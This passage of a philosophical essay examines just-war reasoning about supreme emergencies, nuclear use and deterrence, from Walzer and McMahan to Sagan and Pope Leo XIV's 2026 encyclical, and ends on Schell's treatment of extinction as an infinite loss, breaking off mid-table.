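Bellamy and Orend accuse Walzer of inconsistency because he rejected utilitarianism throughout his book and then described his exception as "the utilitarianism of extremity". Lund (2011) defends him in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, arguing that the doctrine is "tightly cabined" and fits Walzer's pluralism, the value he placed on political community, and his doubts about whether abstract philosophy can settle pressing political questions. Someone can believe in rights without believing that consequences never matter. Primoratz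 makes the same point and thinks Walzer should have avoided the word "utilitarianism". The charge of inconsistency is therefore weak, but Lund's claim that the doctrine is tightly confined is more doubtful, given the range of dangers Walzer described.

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, reads Walzer as thinking aloud rather than proposing a change to the laws of war. Ordinary restraints depend on certain background circumstances, which may fail when the stakes become high enough, and Waldron takes Walzer to be asking what happens then and what ought to happen. On this reading, no government could cite supreme emergency as a legal permission, which fits Walzer's insistence that the killing is still murder.

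Waldron also considers whether an enemy could claim the exception too. In early 1945 the German state was about to disappear. If the loss of a political community's independence were enough, German leaders could have claimed the exception. Bass reads both Walzer and Rawls as reserving it for states defending liberal principles, but a government that judges its own principles can easily say it qualifies. Primoratz's narrower test handles this case better, because the Allies were not trying to exterminate the Germans.

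### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

International law comes closest to this argument in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which left open whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) attributes this to the state of international law at the time and the facts available to the judges.

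Bass writes that half the judges were persuaded that such use might be lawful. That is a fair description only if "might be" means that they could not rule it out. The Court did not recognize a supreme emergency or say that anyone may aim at civilians. A state whose survival is at stake could use a nuclear weapon against a fleet at sea, so a judge could leave the question open while accepting the principle of discrimination. The category that the Court left open is also broader than Walzer's in one respect, since a state can cease to exist without its people being massacred or enslaved.

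Bass asks whether a supreme emergency could justify acquiring nuclear weapons, as opposed to using them. He considers it one of the two most convincing arguments, along with self-defence, but allows it only under strict conditions. The government should face a radically illiberal enemy and have exhausted every other reasonable military and diplomatic option. It should answer to its own citizens, use the weapons only for defence, not help other countries get them, and work to get rid of them once the danger has passed.

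Timing is a serious difficulty because nuclear weapons take years to build. A government that waits for the emergency may be too late, and one that starts early arms itself before it has the justification. India began building up its nuclear technology in secret in 1948, soon after independence. Governments also keep the weapons after the emergency has ended. The United States still has its arsenal, although the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Bass thinks Israel comes closest to qualifying today, but he would require it to have tried everything reasonable to make peace. He concludes that probably no existing strategic arsenal meets his standard.

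The first atomic bomb had the same history. Many of the scientists who pressed for it were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get one first. Walzer notes that in November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. The emergency that had motivated them was over, but the project continued, and the Americans used the bomb against Japan.

### From the survival of a state to the survival of humanity

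If a threat to destroy one people can justify killing civilians, a threat to destroy everyone might seem to justify it more easily. This argument is right that the danger is graver. Walzer, in a later essay that Primoratz quotes, *Emergency Ethics*, called the loss of a community's continuing life greater than any loss people can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". Primoratz likewise thinks that a threat to several peoples gives a stronger reason than a threat to one.

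Some of Walzer's reasoning does not apply when the survival of humanity is at stake, though. He argued that leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law but "cannot sacrifice their countrymen", which is a claim about what a leader owes a particular people. No leader holds a similar office for humanity, and the civilians a leader would kill are part of the humanity the killing is meant to save. An appeal to human survival is less open to the charge of favouring one's own side, but it has to rest on the size of the loss alone, and Walzer was reluctant to justify killing civilians by numbers alone.

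Imminence is a bigger problem, because many threats to humanity are small probabilities that persist for decades. Suppose a disaster that would kill 8 billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year. An attack that removed only an eighth of one year's risk would prevent 1 million expected deaths, enough to reach the threshold in the earlier example. The same would be true every year after that, so the exception would have no end, whereas Walzer's exception for Britain lasted about two years. Walzer saw this difficulty with nuclear deterrence, writing in 1977 that supreme emergency had "become a permanent condition".

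A defender can reply that imminence matters only because it shows that other options have run out. If an asteroid were going to strike the Earth in ten years but engineers could deflect it only this month, it would be foolish to wait until it was close. On this view, the last chance to act must be about to pass, even if the harm is still years away. This amendment is reasonable, and it agrees with Walzer's own condition that no other means of winning should be available.

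But the last chance to prevent a disaster is much harder to identify than an approaching army. In 1940 anyone could see that France had fallen. People who fear a disaster that has never happened have to estimate when the last chance will pass, and they can sincerely believe every year that it is about to. By Primoratz's standard, they would also need strong reasons to think that the attack would work and that nothing else would. The same requirements apply to anyone who proposes attacking data centers to prevent an AI catastrophe. A threat to humanity's survival therefore strengthens the case for an exception by raising the stakes, but it also makes it harder to prove that an attack is the last chance and would work. If the exception doesn't require imminence or something equally demanding, any risk of extinction would suspend the protection of civilians for as long as the risk remained.

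## Nuclear use and nuclear threats under the just-war criteria

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Governments have relied on it since the early Cold War, so an exception meant for a short supreme emergency fits it badly. Most of the churchmen and philosophers who wrote about deterrence in the 1980s applied the ordinary just-war criteria without asking for an exception. They found the use of nuclear weapons fairly easy to judge, but the threat to use them very hard.

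### Attacks on cities

An attack meant to destroy a city fails the just-war test of discrimination because it aims at people who are not fighting. The American Catholic bishops began their judgments on nuclear strategy with this point in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter they adopted by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference. They applied it to retaliation as well, writing that no Christian could rightly carry out an order to kill an enemy's civilians, even if that enemy had already struck American cities.

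Some people think citizens share the guilt of an aggressive government. Gerald Dworkin points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that fallout would also harm people in other countries, who are noncombatants even on the broadest view of collective responsibility. An attacker would not usually aim at them, so their deaths count mainly in judging proportionality.

A few writers were more permissive. McMahan cites Graham Leonard, then bishop of London, as apparently believing that deliberately killing masses of innocent people with nuclear weapons could be morally acceptable in a fallen world, which suspends discrimination outright. The political scientist William O'Brien was more cautious in *The Conduct of Just and Limited War* (1981). He opposed attacks on cities but treated discrimination as a relative rule, under which armies must concentrate on military targets and limit civilian deaths. A limited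 nuclear war could be just on that reading, but discrimination adds little to proportionality once it is a matter of degree.

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey considered the ban on aiming at civilians absolute. He thought a government might still fire nuclear weapons at military forces, provided the unintended civilian deaths were proportionate.

### Limited strikes and escalation

Some uses of nuclear weapons would kill few civilians or none. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny lists several in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985): intercepting ballistic missiles, attacking submarines with nuclear depth charges, and exploding a warhead in an uninhabited area as a demonstration. McMahan adds strikes on remote military bases that have a reasonable chance of bringing a war to a favourable settlement. Such strikes might break neither rule when considered in isolation.

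Real war plans, however, included many military targets in cities. The bishops learned that American planners had identified 60 military targets inside Moscow and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials admitted to them that a substantial exchange confined to military targets might kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. In a British exercise called Square Leg, planners assumed that no bombs would fall on inner London and that five targets around its edge would be hit, yet Kenny reports an estimate of 5 million deaths in the London area within two months.

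The bishops concluded that an honest intention to spare civilians was not enough to justify a strike. They thought it perverse to defend using a weapon that "indirectly" killed a million innocent people who happened to live near a military target. They applied a separate test of proportionality, and many strikes that might have passed the test of discrimination failed on proportionality.

The bishops also doubted that a nuclear war could stay small. They questioned whether leaders would know what was happening and could make precise decisions under pressure with fragmentary information. Computer errors had already occurred in peacetime, and nobody could promise that they would stop during a war. The bishops put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a nuclear exchange could stay limited, and they rejected the first use of nuclear weapons on any scale.

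Kenny gives practical reasons for the same doubt. Seven command organisations, working in six languages, controlled the nuclear weapons intended for use in Europe. They might have had ten minutes to respond to a Soviet cruise missile. American commanders who lost contact with their headquarters in wartime apparently had authority to fire on their own initiative, which would have made the war almost impossible to stop.

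Even a small chance of such a war can make a strike disproportionate. In the earlier example, the strike would save 1 million lives in expectation, but an added one-in-8,000 risk of a war that kills everyone alive would cancel that benefit. The larger the catastrophe, the surer a commander has to be that the strike will not cause it. The existential stakes here, the possible loss of humanity, make proportionality stricter.

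Defenders of the strike can fairly say that holding back also risks escalation, and that only the difference between the two risks counts. They then have to show that the strike adds almost nothing to the risk or even reduces it. McMahan observes that the threat of a limited strike is credible because the strike might escalate, so this argument is awkward for anyone who also relies on limited strikes as a deterrent.

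Some defenders argued that the Soviets alone would be to blame if they answered a limited strike by destroying Western cities. Kenny agreed that the Soviets would be mainly responsible, but he thought that a government that foresaw the retaliation and attacked anyway would share the blame. Others argued that massive retaliation was far from certain. Kenny replied that deterrence itself assumes that an uncertain risk of catastrophe is reason enough to hold back, so the risk should restrain NATO as well as Moscow.

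None of these writers suspends proportionality. They differ mostly over how likely escalation is. McMahan allows that in some conceivable cases it would be very unlikely. Ramsey and O'Brien based a policy on such cases, while the bishops could not see any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war. The bishops were a little less definite about retaliation against military targets, though they expressed "profound skepticism" about any use.

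### From wrongful use to wrongful intentions

Many advocates of deterrence accept these judgments and reply that, as long as the threat works, nobody fires anything. McMahan examined the most familiar answer to them, which he called the Deontologist's Argument:

- It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a government has to threaten in order to deter.
- It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
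- Deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.
- So deterrence is wrong, even if it succeeds and nobody ever uses the weapons.

A conditional intention is an intention to act if a stated condition occurs, such as to retaliate if an enemy attacks. The argument doesn't depend on every possible use of nuclear weapons being wrong because, as Kenny notes, nobody claims that depth charges and demonstration shots alone would deter a superpower.

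Common sense largely supports the claim about intentions. People still blame a would-be murderer when a locked door stops him. McMahan thinks a conditional intention involves the same commitment, since only circumstances outside the person's full control keep him from acting on it. Kenny argues that if an act is wrong in every circumstance, intending to do it in one particular circumstance is wrong too. By contrast, a judge may intend to imprison a defendant if a jury convicts him, because imprisoning convicted people is permissible.

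Some other writers defended the claim by saying that forming an intention makes the act more likely. McMahan replied that the argument then rests on an ordinary estimate of consequences, and that the intention to retaliate might do more to prevent nuclear war than to cause it. The philosopher Stanley Benn said that the intention corrupts the people who hold it. McMahan found it bizarre to object to deterrence because of what it did to Ronald Reagan or Margaret Thatcher when millions of other people might die if it failed. He therefore assumed, as most supporters of the argument do, that a wrongful intention is wrong in itself.

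### Whether deterrence needs the intention

One objection to the argument is that leaders may be bluffing or may not have decided what they would do, and the enemy's uncertainty deters him. McMahan thought this did not describe American policy. Harry Truman had destroyed two cities under less provocation than a nuclear attack would have given Reagan, and McMahan saw no sign that Reagan would be more reluctant.

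A president who was bluffing about using nuclear weapons would still need officers who really intended to use them if ordered, because an enemy would soon find out if everyone in the chain of command were pretending or undecided. Voters in a democracy can't support a bluff that is kept secret from them, so when they support deterrence they authorize somebody to intend to carry out the threat.

Kenny conceded more, accepting that deterrence came mainly from the power to destroy. He borrowed the term "existential deterrent" from McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser. It refers to the fear that the weapons' mere existence produces, not to existential risk. Supreme policymakers need only keep open the option of using the weapons. Kenny called this willingness rather than intention, but he held that being willing to do something absolutely wrong is also absolutely wrong.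 Everyone below the policymakers must be ready to massacre millions of people if ordered to. Kenny regarded soldiering as an honourable profession, and he was horrified that this readiness had become a mark of a good serviceman.

Ramsey suggested another solution, in which an enemy would fear the civilian deaths that strikes on his forces would unavoidably cause, so nobody would have to intend to kill civilians. Decades later, a critic made a version of this argument privately to the political scientist Scott Sagan, saying that reducing collateral damage would weaken deterrence. Sagan replies in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) that damage a government uses for deterrence is no longer collateral.

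Ramsey could reply that knowing the enemy fears a side effect is different from wanting it. That seems right as far as it goes, and a government's choice of weapons can show whether it wants the side effect. A government that sincerely regrets it will switch to more accurate or less powerful weapons when it can. If it keeps the cruder weapons because they would kill more civilians, it intends those deaths.

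### McMahan's objections

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought this argument against it failed. He began with a dilemma about whether the ban on the intention is absolute.

If the ban on the intention isn't absolute, consequences can override it, and defenders of deterrence can admit that the intention is an evil but say that peace and independence outweigh it. McMahan thinks that if the ban is absolute, running a successful deterrent for forty years is as wrong as waging nuclear war. He reasons that the stronger a duty is, the more wrong it is to break and the harder a breach is to excuse. Nothing excuses breaching an absolute duty, so all such breaches are equally wrong.

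This part of McMahan's case is open to doubt, because an absolutist may say that no circumstances permit either torture or genocide and still think genocide far more wrong. McMahan grants that using the weapons would have worse results and show a more depraved character, but he insists that the two acts would still be equal in their intrinsic nature. It is hard to see why an absolutist must agree. The view McMahan attacks does have a basis in Catholic thought, since the moralist J. Bryan Hehir reported the traditional teaching that a settled intention to do evil carries the same guilt as doing it.

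His examples are a stronger objection. In one, two small nuclear states, Sinceria and Incertia, face the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have been persuaded that such an intention is wrong, so they deliberately leave undecided whether they would retaliate, knowing that they might fire if attacked. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia.

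Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would then retaliate 90% of the time, while Incertia has a 5% chance of being attacked and would retaliate 40% of the time. Sinceria's chance of firing is therefore 0.9%, and Incertia's is 2%. According to the wrongful-intentions argument, Sinceria's policy is wrong and Incertia's is not, even though Incertia is more than twice as likely to commit the massacre.

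This example does not refute Kenny's version of the argument. Incertia's leaders have kept mass killing open as an option, and Kenny would condemn them for that willingness.

McMahan's other example is harder to answer. He imagines being a head of state who alone can release his country's weapons and knows he never would. If he disarms, an implacable enemy will probably attack. If he bluffs, the enemy almost certainly won't, and there is no chance that his weapons will kill anyone. Yet his officers sincerely intend to fire if he orders it, so the policy involves the forbidden intention. McMahan thinks it would be his duty to bluff. The reply that only the officers do wrong would also imply that voters could demand a deterrent and leave the guilt to their leaders, which no supporter of the argument would accept.

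McMahan proposed instead that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that risks such an act in one's own name. This version of the objection applies equally to Sinceria and Incertia, and it allows the lone leader to bluff. It is no longer absolute, since it may be outweighed if abandoning deterrence would have much worse consequences than keeping it. Whether it is outweighed depends on the size of the risk and on how much the loss of future generations counts, which McMahan discussed elsewhere.

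Kenny disliked talk of "risking" one's own future crimes. He argued that a man who says he wants to end an affair but keeps visiting places where he will meet his lover is deceiving himself if he calls another meeting a risk. McMahan answered in a footnote that a violent man who buys a gun does risk killing someone, and is responsible for buying it. The two examples are compatible, since in both the person is to blame for what he does now. Talk of risk also suits citizens better than it suits an individual, because a different government may be in power when the crisis comes.

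### Kavka's paradox and Walzer's comparison

Gregory Kavka had challenged the claim about intentions on different grounds in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He described a situation in which the only likely way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would achieve nothing that could justify the harm. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that one knows it would be wrong to carry out.

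This looks paradoxical because people usually judge an intention by the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also has its own effect, preventing the attack. If it succeeds, the intended act never happens, so the act is a poor guide to whether forming the intention was right.

The British Jesuit Gerard Hughes made a similar case. He doubted that an intention was clearly immoral if nothing else could make it certain that some terrible circumstances would never arise, and there was a duty to prevent them. Bishop B.C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never occur. Since no deterrent is certain to work, the intention is real and so is the chance of acting on it. Kenny thought this reply decisive. It works against Hughes's argument, which assumed certainty, but not against Kavka's, which requires only a large reduction in the chance of attack.

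Another difficulty, which Kavka identified, is that a good and rational leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong and pointless can't simply decide to intend it. He may have to make himself a worse person, or hand the decision to people or machines that will retaliate. Kavka thought it can be right for him to try. This strengthens the earlier complaint about corruption, because the policy now depends on producing people who will do what its designers know to be murder.

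Kavka holds that the principle of discrimination still applies to acts, so retaliating against cities is wrong even after the enemy has launched its missiles. But he denies that intending an act must be wrong whenever the act itself is wrong. He later proposed a separate rule for choosing between potential disasters.

Walzer went further and argued for an exception. He had described supreme emergency as a permanent condition of the nuclear age, and he acknowledged that threatening civilians was wrong. In a passage McMahan quotes, he wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it", and that doing it would be so terrible that the threat seems defensible in comparison. The British official Arthur Hockaday similarly called deterrence the most likely way to ensure that neither side used nuclear weapons.

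McMahan calls it absurd to say that deterrence is the best way to ensure that a country never uses its own nuclear weapons, since a country that gives them up can't use them. The claim makes sense only if it means that deterrence is the best way to prevent anyone from waging nuclear war.

Even then, the terribleness of nuclear war doesn't settle whether deterrence is the better policy, because that depends on how much the threat reduces the chance of attack. Suppose that a country without a deterrent has a 10% chance of suffering a nuclear attack that would kill 50 million people. With a deterrent, the chance is 2%, but the country would certainly retaliate if attacked and kill another 50 million. Disarming then results in 5 million expected deaths and deterrence in 2 million. If every weapon were ten times as deadly, the figures would be 50 million and 20 million, so deterrence would still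 be better by the same ratio. If deterrence only lowered the chance of attack to 6%, it would be the worse policy in both cases.

The comparison changes again if a disarmed country would not be destroyed. Kenny pointed out that it could usually avoid a nuclear attack by giving in. It would lose its independence, perhaps for a long time, but most of its people would live. In that case, the more terrible nuclear war is, the worse deterrence looks, and Walzer's reasoning counts against his own conclusion.

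### The bishops and the absolutists

The Catholic bishops wrote that no one may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence, and they found that planned American strikes would be disproportionate. They still accepted deterrence on three conditions: its only purpose should be to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, the arsenal should be no larger than that purpose required, and the policy should be a step towards disarmament. They opposed plans for winning a nuclear war but did not recommend that the United States disarm alone.

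Pope John Paul II had influenced the bishops by telling the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence on the way to disarmament "may still be judged morally acceptable". The chairman of their drafting committee, Archbishop Joseph Bernardin, may also have influenced them. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* cites Jim Castelli's account that Bernardin opened the committee's work by announcing that its one ground rule was not to support unilateral nuclear disarmament under any circumstances. If that is accurate, the committee ruled out one conclusion before examining the arguments for it.

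McMahan took the letter as evidence that the bishops did not believe what the wrongful-intentions argument implies, since they accepted deterrence conditionally but would never have accepted the burning of cities on any condition. Barrie Paskins, a British philosopher who thought deterrence rested on an immoral intention, also wanted to withdraw from it gradually. He compared the West to a man whose mistress would kill herself if he suddenly left her. The comparison appeals to consequences, which a strict absolutist cannot do.

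The bishops can be read more charitably. American officials had assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such, and the bishops may have thought a government could keep weapons for their deterrent effect while resolving never to use them wrongly. Cardinal Basil Hume in Britain held a similar view. Kenny agreed that deterrence without use is at least consistent. Once deterrence has failed, a retaliatory strike can't make it succeed. But a government that announced this resolution might no longer deter anyone, and one that kept it secret would still be training its forces to fire.

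Germain Grisez, a Catholic philosopher, rejected the compromise before the bishops had published it. In *If the Present United States Nuclear Deterrent Is Evil* (1982), he argued that a country may not maintain an evil deterrent while it waits for mutual disarmament. He objected to the intent to kill contained in the American threat, not to the weapons for being nuclear, for killing or for deterring. He denied that anyone could excuse this intent as a lesser evil. In a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he said that everyone who shared the intent should repent and help dismantle the deterrent at once, whatever the Soviet Union might then do.

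In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez (1987) argued that ordinary morality placed two conflicting demands on the West. The New York Review of Books quotes them as saying that morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets and also excludes the intent to kill innocents. They held that the prohibition on intending to kill innocents admits no exceptions, so the duty to resist must give way wherever resistance depends on that intention. According to Peace Magazine's *The Crime of Deterrence*, they concluded that people living in countries that practise nuclear deterrence have a moral duty to disarm unilaterally.

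This is discrimination in its strictest form, applied to intentions as well as acts. Nothing can outweigh it, not even conquest. The just-war historian James Turner Johnson, reviewing the book in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, called its argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. He thought the book confused a principle that grew out of history and prudence with the absolute command not to slay the innocent. If he is right, the principle could change or admit exceptions, but it would not follow that a threat to kill tens of millions of people is one of them.

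McMahan's lone bluffer, who will never fire and whose bluff saves millions, is also a difficulty for Finnis and his colleagues. They can consistently call the bluff wrong because it relies on other people's murderous intentions, but forbidding it would mean letting a great many people die so that some officers do not hold an intention on which nobody will ever act. Their case looks stronger against real deterrents, where no single person has that much control and the weapons might well be used.

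### Nye's conditional acceptance

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had run nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, set out a middle position in a 1986 book and returned to it in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023). He judges policies by their intentions, means and consequences together, and thinks each of these can outweigh another. He considers deterrence neither wholly right nor wholly wrong.

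He starts from what he calls the usability paradox. An enemy will not be deterred unless there is some prospect that the weapons will be used, but the more usable they are, the more likely a disaster becomes. Nye derives five maxims for living with this problem:

- Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
- Minimize harm to innocent people.
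- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Try to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

Nye's argument depends heavily on the last maxim. He cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and governments cut it by a fifth each year, the total chance over all future time is about 5%. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of a war within a century would be about 63%. Nye says that people can live moral lives with a cumulative risk of 5%, a figure that assumes governments keep reducing the risk.

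Nye suspends none of the just-war criteria, but he relaxes discrimination by allowing a threat that might involve killing many civilians if the threat makes such killing less likely. Ramsey had compared nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive carefully. Nye replies that citizens do not suffer the anxiety that the babies would. But the scheme would be wrong even if the babies slept through every journey, because it would still put them in danger.

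### The reassessments of 2023

Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative accepts Nye's maxims but argues that deterrence meets none of them. In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), she asks whether a state may still claim self-defence if its defence could starve billions of people in other countries or bring humanity close to extinction. She says a nuclear response has no moral justification if it escalates until the harm is out of proportion to its military aims. This is the bishops' argument about escalation, here applied to harm that extends well beyond the countries at war.

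She also doubts that governments can treat the weapons as abnormal while they plan, build and rehearse for their use. The United States and Russia keep thousands on high alert. Every proposal to cut their number or take them off alert meets the objection that it would weaken deterrence, which makes Nye's last two maxims hard to follow. A mistake or a false warning could start a war that no threat would have prevented.

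Rohlfing asks whether any level of man-made existential risk is acceptable. If none is, abolition also has a problem, because governments would still know how to make the weapons and might race to rebuild them in a crisis. She proposes strict controls on nuclear technology to address this. The controls might make abolition much safer than deterrence, but she would have to show this by comparing the two risks, not by claiming that no risk is acceptable. Much of her dispute with Nye is factual, since they agree on what a just policy would have to do but disagree about whether a nuclear state can do it.

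Sagan tries to preserve deterrence without threatening civilians. He would have the United States threaten an adversary's military forces and senior leaders, using conventional weapons wherever they could destroy the target. He argues that personalist dictators may care little about their own civilians but do care about their armies, their hold on power and their lives. He would also have the United States renounce attacks on civilians, even in reprisal for attacks on its own. Hardly anyone argued for a similar right of reprisal, to behead prisoners, when the Islamic State beheaded its captives.

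Technology has made this more plausible than it was in the 1980s. The Polaris missiles that the United States deployed in 1960 carried 600-kiloton warheads, and half of them would have landed more than a mile from their targets. A current American bomb, the B61-12, usually lands within 100 feet of its target, and its crew can set its yield as low as 2% of the Hiroshima bomb's. In 2013 the Obama administration also declared that American nuclear plans must follow the principles of distinction (the legal term for discrimination) and proportionality, and that the United States would not intentionally target civilians.

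Kenny concluded that no use of nuclear weapons was both morally permissible and destructive enough to deter. Sagan answers that threatening the right targets would be enough to deter. If he is right, the wrongful-intentions argument's claim that deterrence requires a threat of mass murder is false.

The danger of escalation remains. Sagan acknowledges that smaller weapons may tempt leaders to use them, and that leaders who are threatened may fear a sudden decapitating strike. Kenny had also warned that attacking the enemy's command could leave nobody to end the war.

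Sagan also describes a 2016 war game in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltics. One group of American officials chose a conventional counterattack on Russian forces. Another preferred to fire nuclear weapons at military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thinks the first group was right. Discrimination alone would not have ruled out the strike on Belarus, because it was not aimed at civilians, so the officials who preferred it most needed to apply necessity and proportionality.

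### Leo XIV and the word "outdated"

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV appeared to discard the criteria that all these writers had used. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about protecting the human person in the age of AI, he wrote that just-war theory is "now outdated" and that people had too often used it to justify any kind of war (Leo XIV, 2026, para. 192). He made the statement "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In paragraph 203 he lamented the erosion of proportionality.

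Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican office for human development, seemed to confirm the break. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war* reports that he told reporters after the encyclical's presentation that "one cannot talk about just war", only of a right to self-defence. Some Catholic commentators objected. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* describes a step away from almost two millennia of Church history and from the pope's own Augustinian tradition.

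Others thought the change was smaller than it sounded. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues, as do the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser, that Leo still uses just-war criteria when he assesses new military technology. The theologian Tobias Winright and four colleagues, in The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), say that calling the theory outdated doesn't excuse anyone from asking when strict self-defence permits armed force.

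Earlier Church teaching supports them. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* notes that the Second Vatican Council distinguished the just defence of a people from the conquest of other nations, and denied that everything becomes fair once a war has begun. The Church had therefore been discussing legitimate defence and its limits for decades before Leo wrote.

There were also recent examples of the misuse Leo complained about. *America* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had invoked just-war theory in reply to the pope without attending to its principles. If politicians mention the theory only to justify a war they have already chosen, a pope would understandably want to stop them from using the label.

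Removing the label makes wars harder to justify, whereas suspending proportionality would make them easier to justify. Nobody can consistently lament the erosion of proportionality and hold that it no longer applies. The old limits also matter more for the right to self-defence than for most rights, because nearly every government with nuclear weapons says it keeps them for defence. A state that answered an invasion by destroying the invader's cities could call that self-defence in the strictest sense. To explain why it was still wrong, a critic would have to appeal to discrimination and proportionality, whatever the theory was called.

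## Treating a possible extinction as an infinite or certain loss

Someone can accept proportionality and still make it useless by treating one side of the comparison as infinite. Walzer came close to this when he called the consequences of a Nazi victory beyond calculation. The journalist Jonathan Schell did it openly with human extinction in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argued that nobody needs to know how likely a nuclear war is to cause extinction, because any chance of it is too much.

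### Schell's argument

Schell did not claim that a nuclear war would certainly end humanity, and he accepted that there were substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely. The war might never happen, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the damage to the ozone layer and climate might be moderate, and nature might withstand even severe damage. But he also thought nobody could be confident about the outcome. Scientists have only one Earth, so they can't test how much nuclear war it would survive, and they had noticed the danger to the ozone layer only in the 1970s.

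His argument from there can be set out in six steps:

1. A full-scale nuclear war might cause human extinction.
2. Extinction would be an infinite loss, because it would end all human purposes for all time.
3. Any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.
4. So a chance of extinction, however small, is morally the same as the certainty of it.
5. So people must treat nuclear weapons as though using them would certainly end the species.
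6. So people have no right to gamble, and must withdraw the threat without delay.

Schell called this use of infinity a mathematical analogy and described the stake as "humanly speaking, infinite", so he may not have meant it literally. But the fourth step works only if the loss is literally infinite. If extinction is an enormous but finite loss, a 1% chance of it is a hundredth as bad as certain extinction.

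The same passage contains a better argument, although Schell introduces it with "in other words", as if it restated the previous one. If humanity loses this gamble, nobody will ever get another chance. People usually learn from disasters, so it is reasonable to leave a wider margin for error when they can't. But probability still matters, because a gambler who could never play again would have every reason to care whether his chance of ruin was 1% or 50%.

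### Why an infinite loss gives no guidance

Suppose extinction has a value of minus infinity and survival has some finite value *v*. A policy with a probability *p* of causing extinction then has this expected value:

*p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × *v* = −∞

The result is the same for every *p* above zero. A policy with a 50% risk of extinction and one with a one-in-a-billion risk both come out at minus infinity, so they rank equal. The value of *v* makes no difference either. If one of the policies would also start a smaller war that killed 100 million people, the two would still rank equal.

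Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Hájek (2003) points out in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that Pascal himself wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* describes a related objection from Richard Jeffrey, R.A. Duff and Hájek. Someone who will believe only if a coin lands heads also has an infinite expected reward, so the wager gives him no reason to prefer believing to tossing the coin.

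*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* replies that if the coin lands tails, the expected reward is no longer infinite, so the person has to choose again. He would presumably keep tossing until he got heads. This doesn't help Schell, because a government that survives a year of nuclear risk faces the same tie the following year. It could escape the tie only by finding a policy with no risk.

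By Schell's own account, abolishing nuclear weapons would not eliminate the risk of extinction. Even if a world council destroyed the weapons, the factories and the blueprints, he wrote, people could rebuild everything within a few decades. By his reasoning, the remaining risk is infinitely bad too, so his argument gives no reason to prefer disarmament to an arms race.

He made a similar claim about guilt. Nye quotes him as saying that people incur "the full burden of guilt for extinguishing our species" merely by preparing to do it. If so, firing the weapons would add no guilt. Nye replied that the claim depends on whether nuclear war is inevitable. Nye thought that people must treat the survival of future generations very carefully, but that doing so "does not require the absence of all risk".

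Dropping the infinity and keeping only the fifth step as a rule of caution makes it possible to rank policies, but the ranking can be wrong. The rule assumes that any nuclear war would cause extinction, so it treats the chance of extinction as equal to the chance of war. Suppose that with large arsenals there is a 1% chance of war, and a 50% chance that a war would cause extinction. With small arsenals there is a 2% chance of war, but only a 1% chance that it would cause extinction. The overall risk of extinction is 0.5% with large arsenals and 0.02% with small ones. The rule favors the large arsenals, although they are 25 times as likely to cause extinction, because it ignores how much more likely people are to survive a war fought with small ones.

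### Two repairs and what they cost

Three hypothetical policies carry different risks of extinction. An arms race carries a 50% risk. A treaty lowers the risk to one in a billion. A war of conquest, in which one power disarms all the others by force, lowers it to 0.9 in a billion but kills 100 million people.

| | Arms race | Treaty | Conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 50% | 1 in a billion | 0.9 in a billion |
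| Certain deaths | 0 | 0 | 100 million |
| Expected loss if extinction is infinitely bad | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Expected loss if extinction counts as 8 billion deaths | 4 billion | 8 | About 100 million |
| Expected loss if extinction counts as 10²⁰ deaths | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 100 billion | 90.1 billion |

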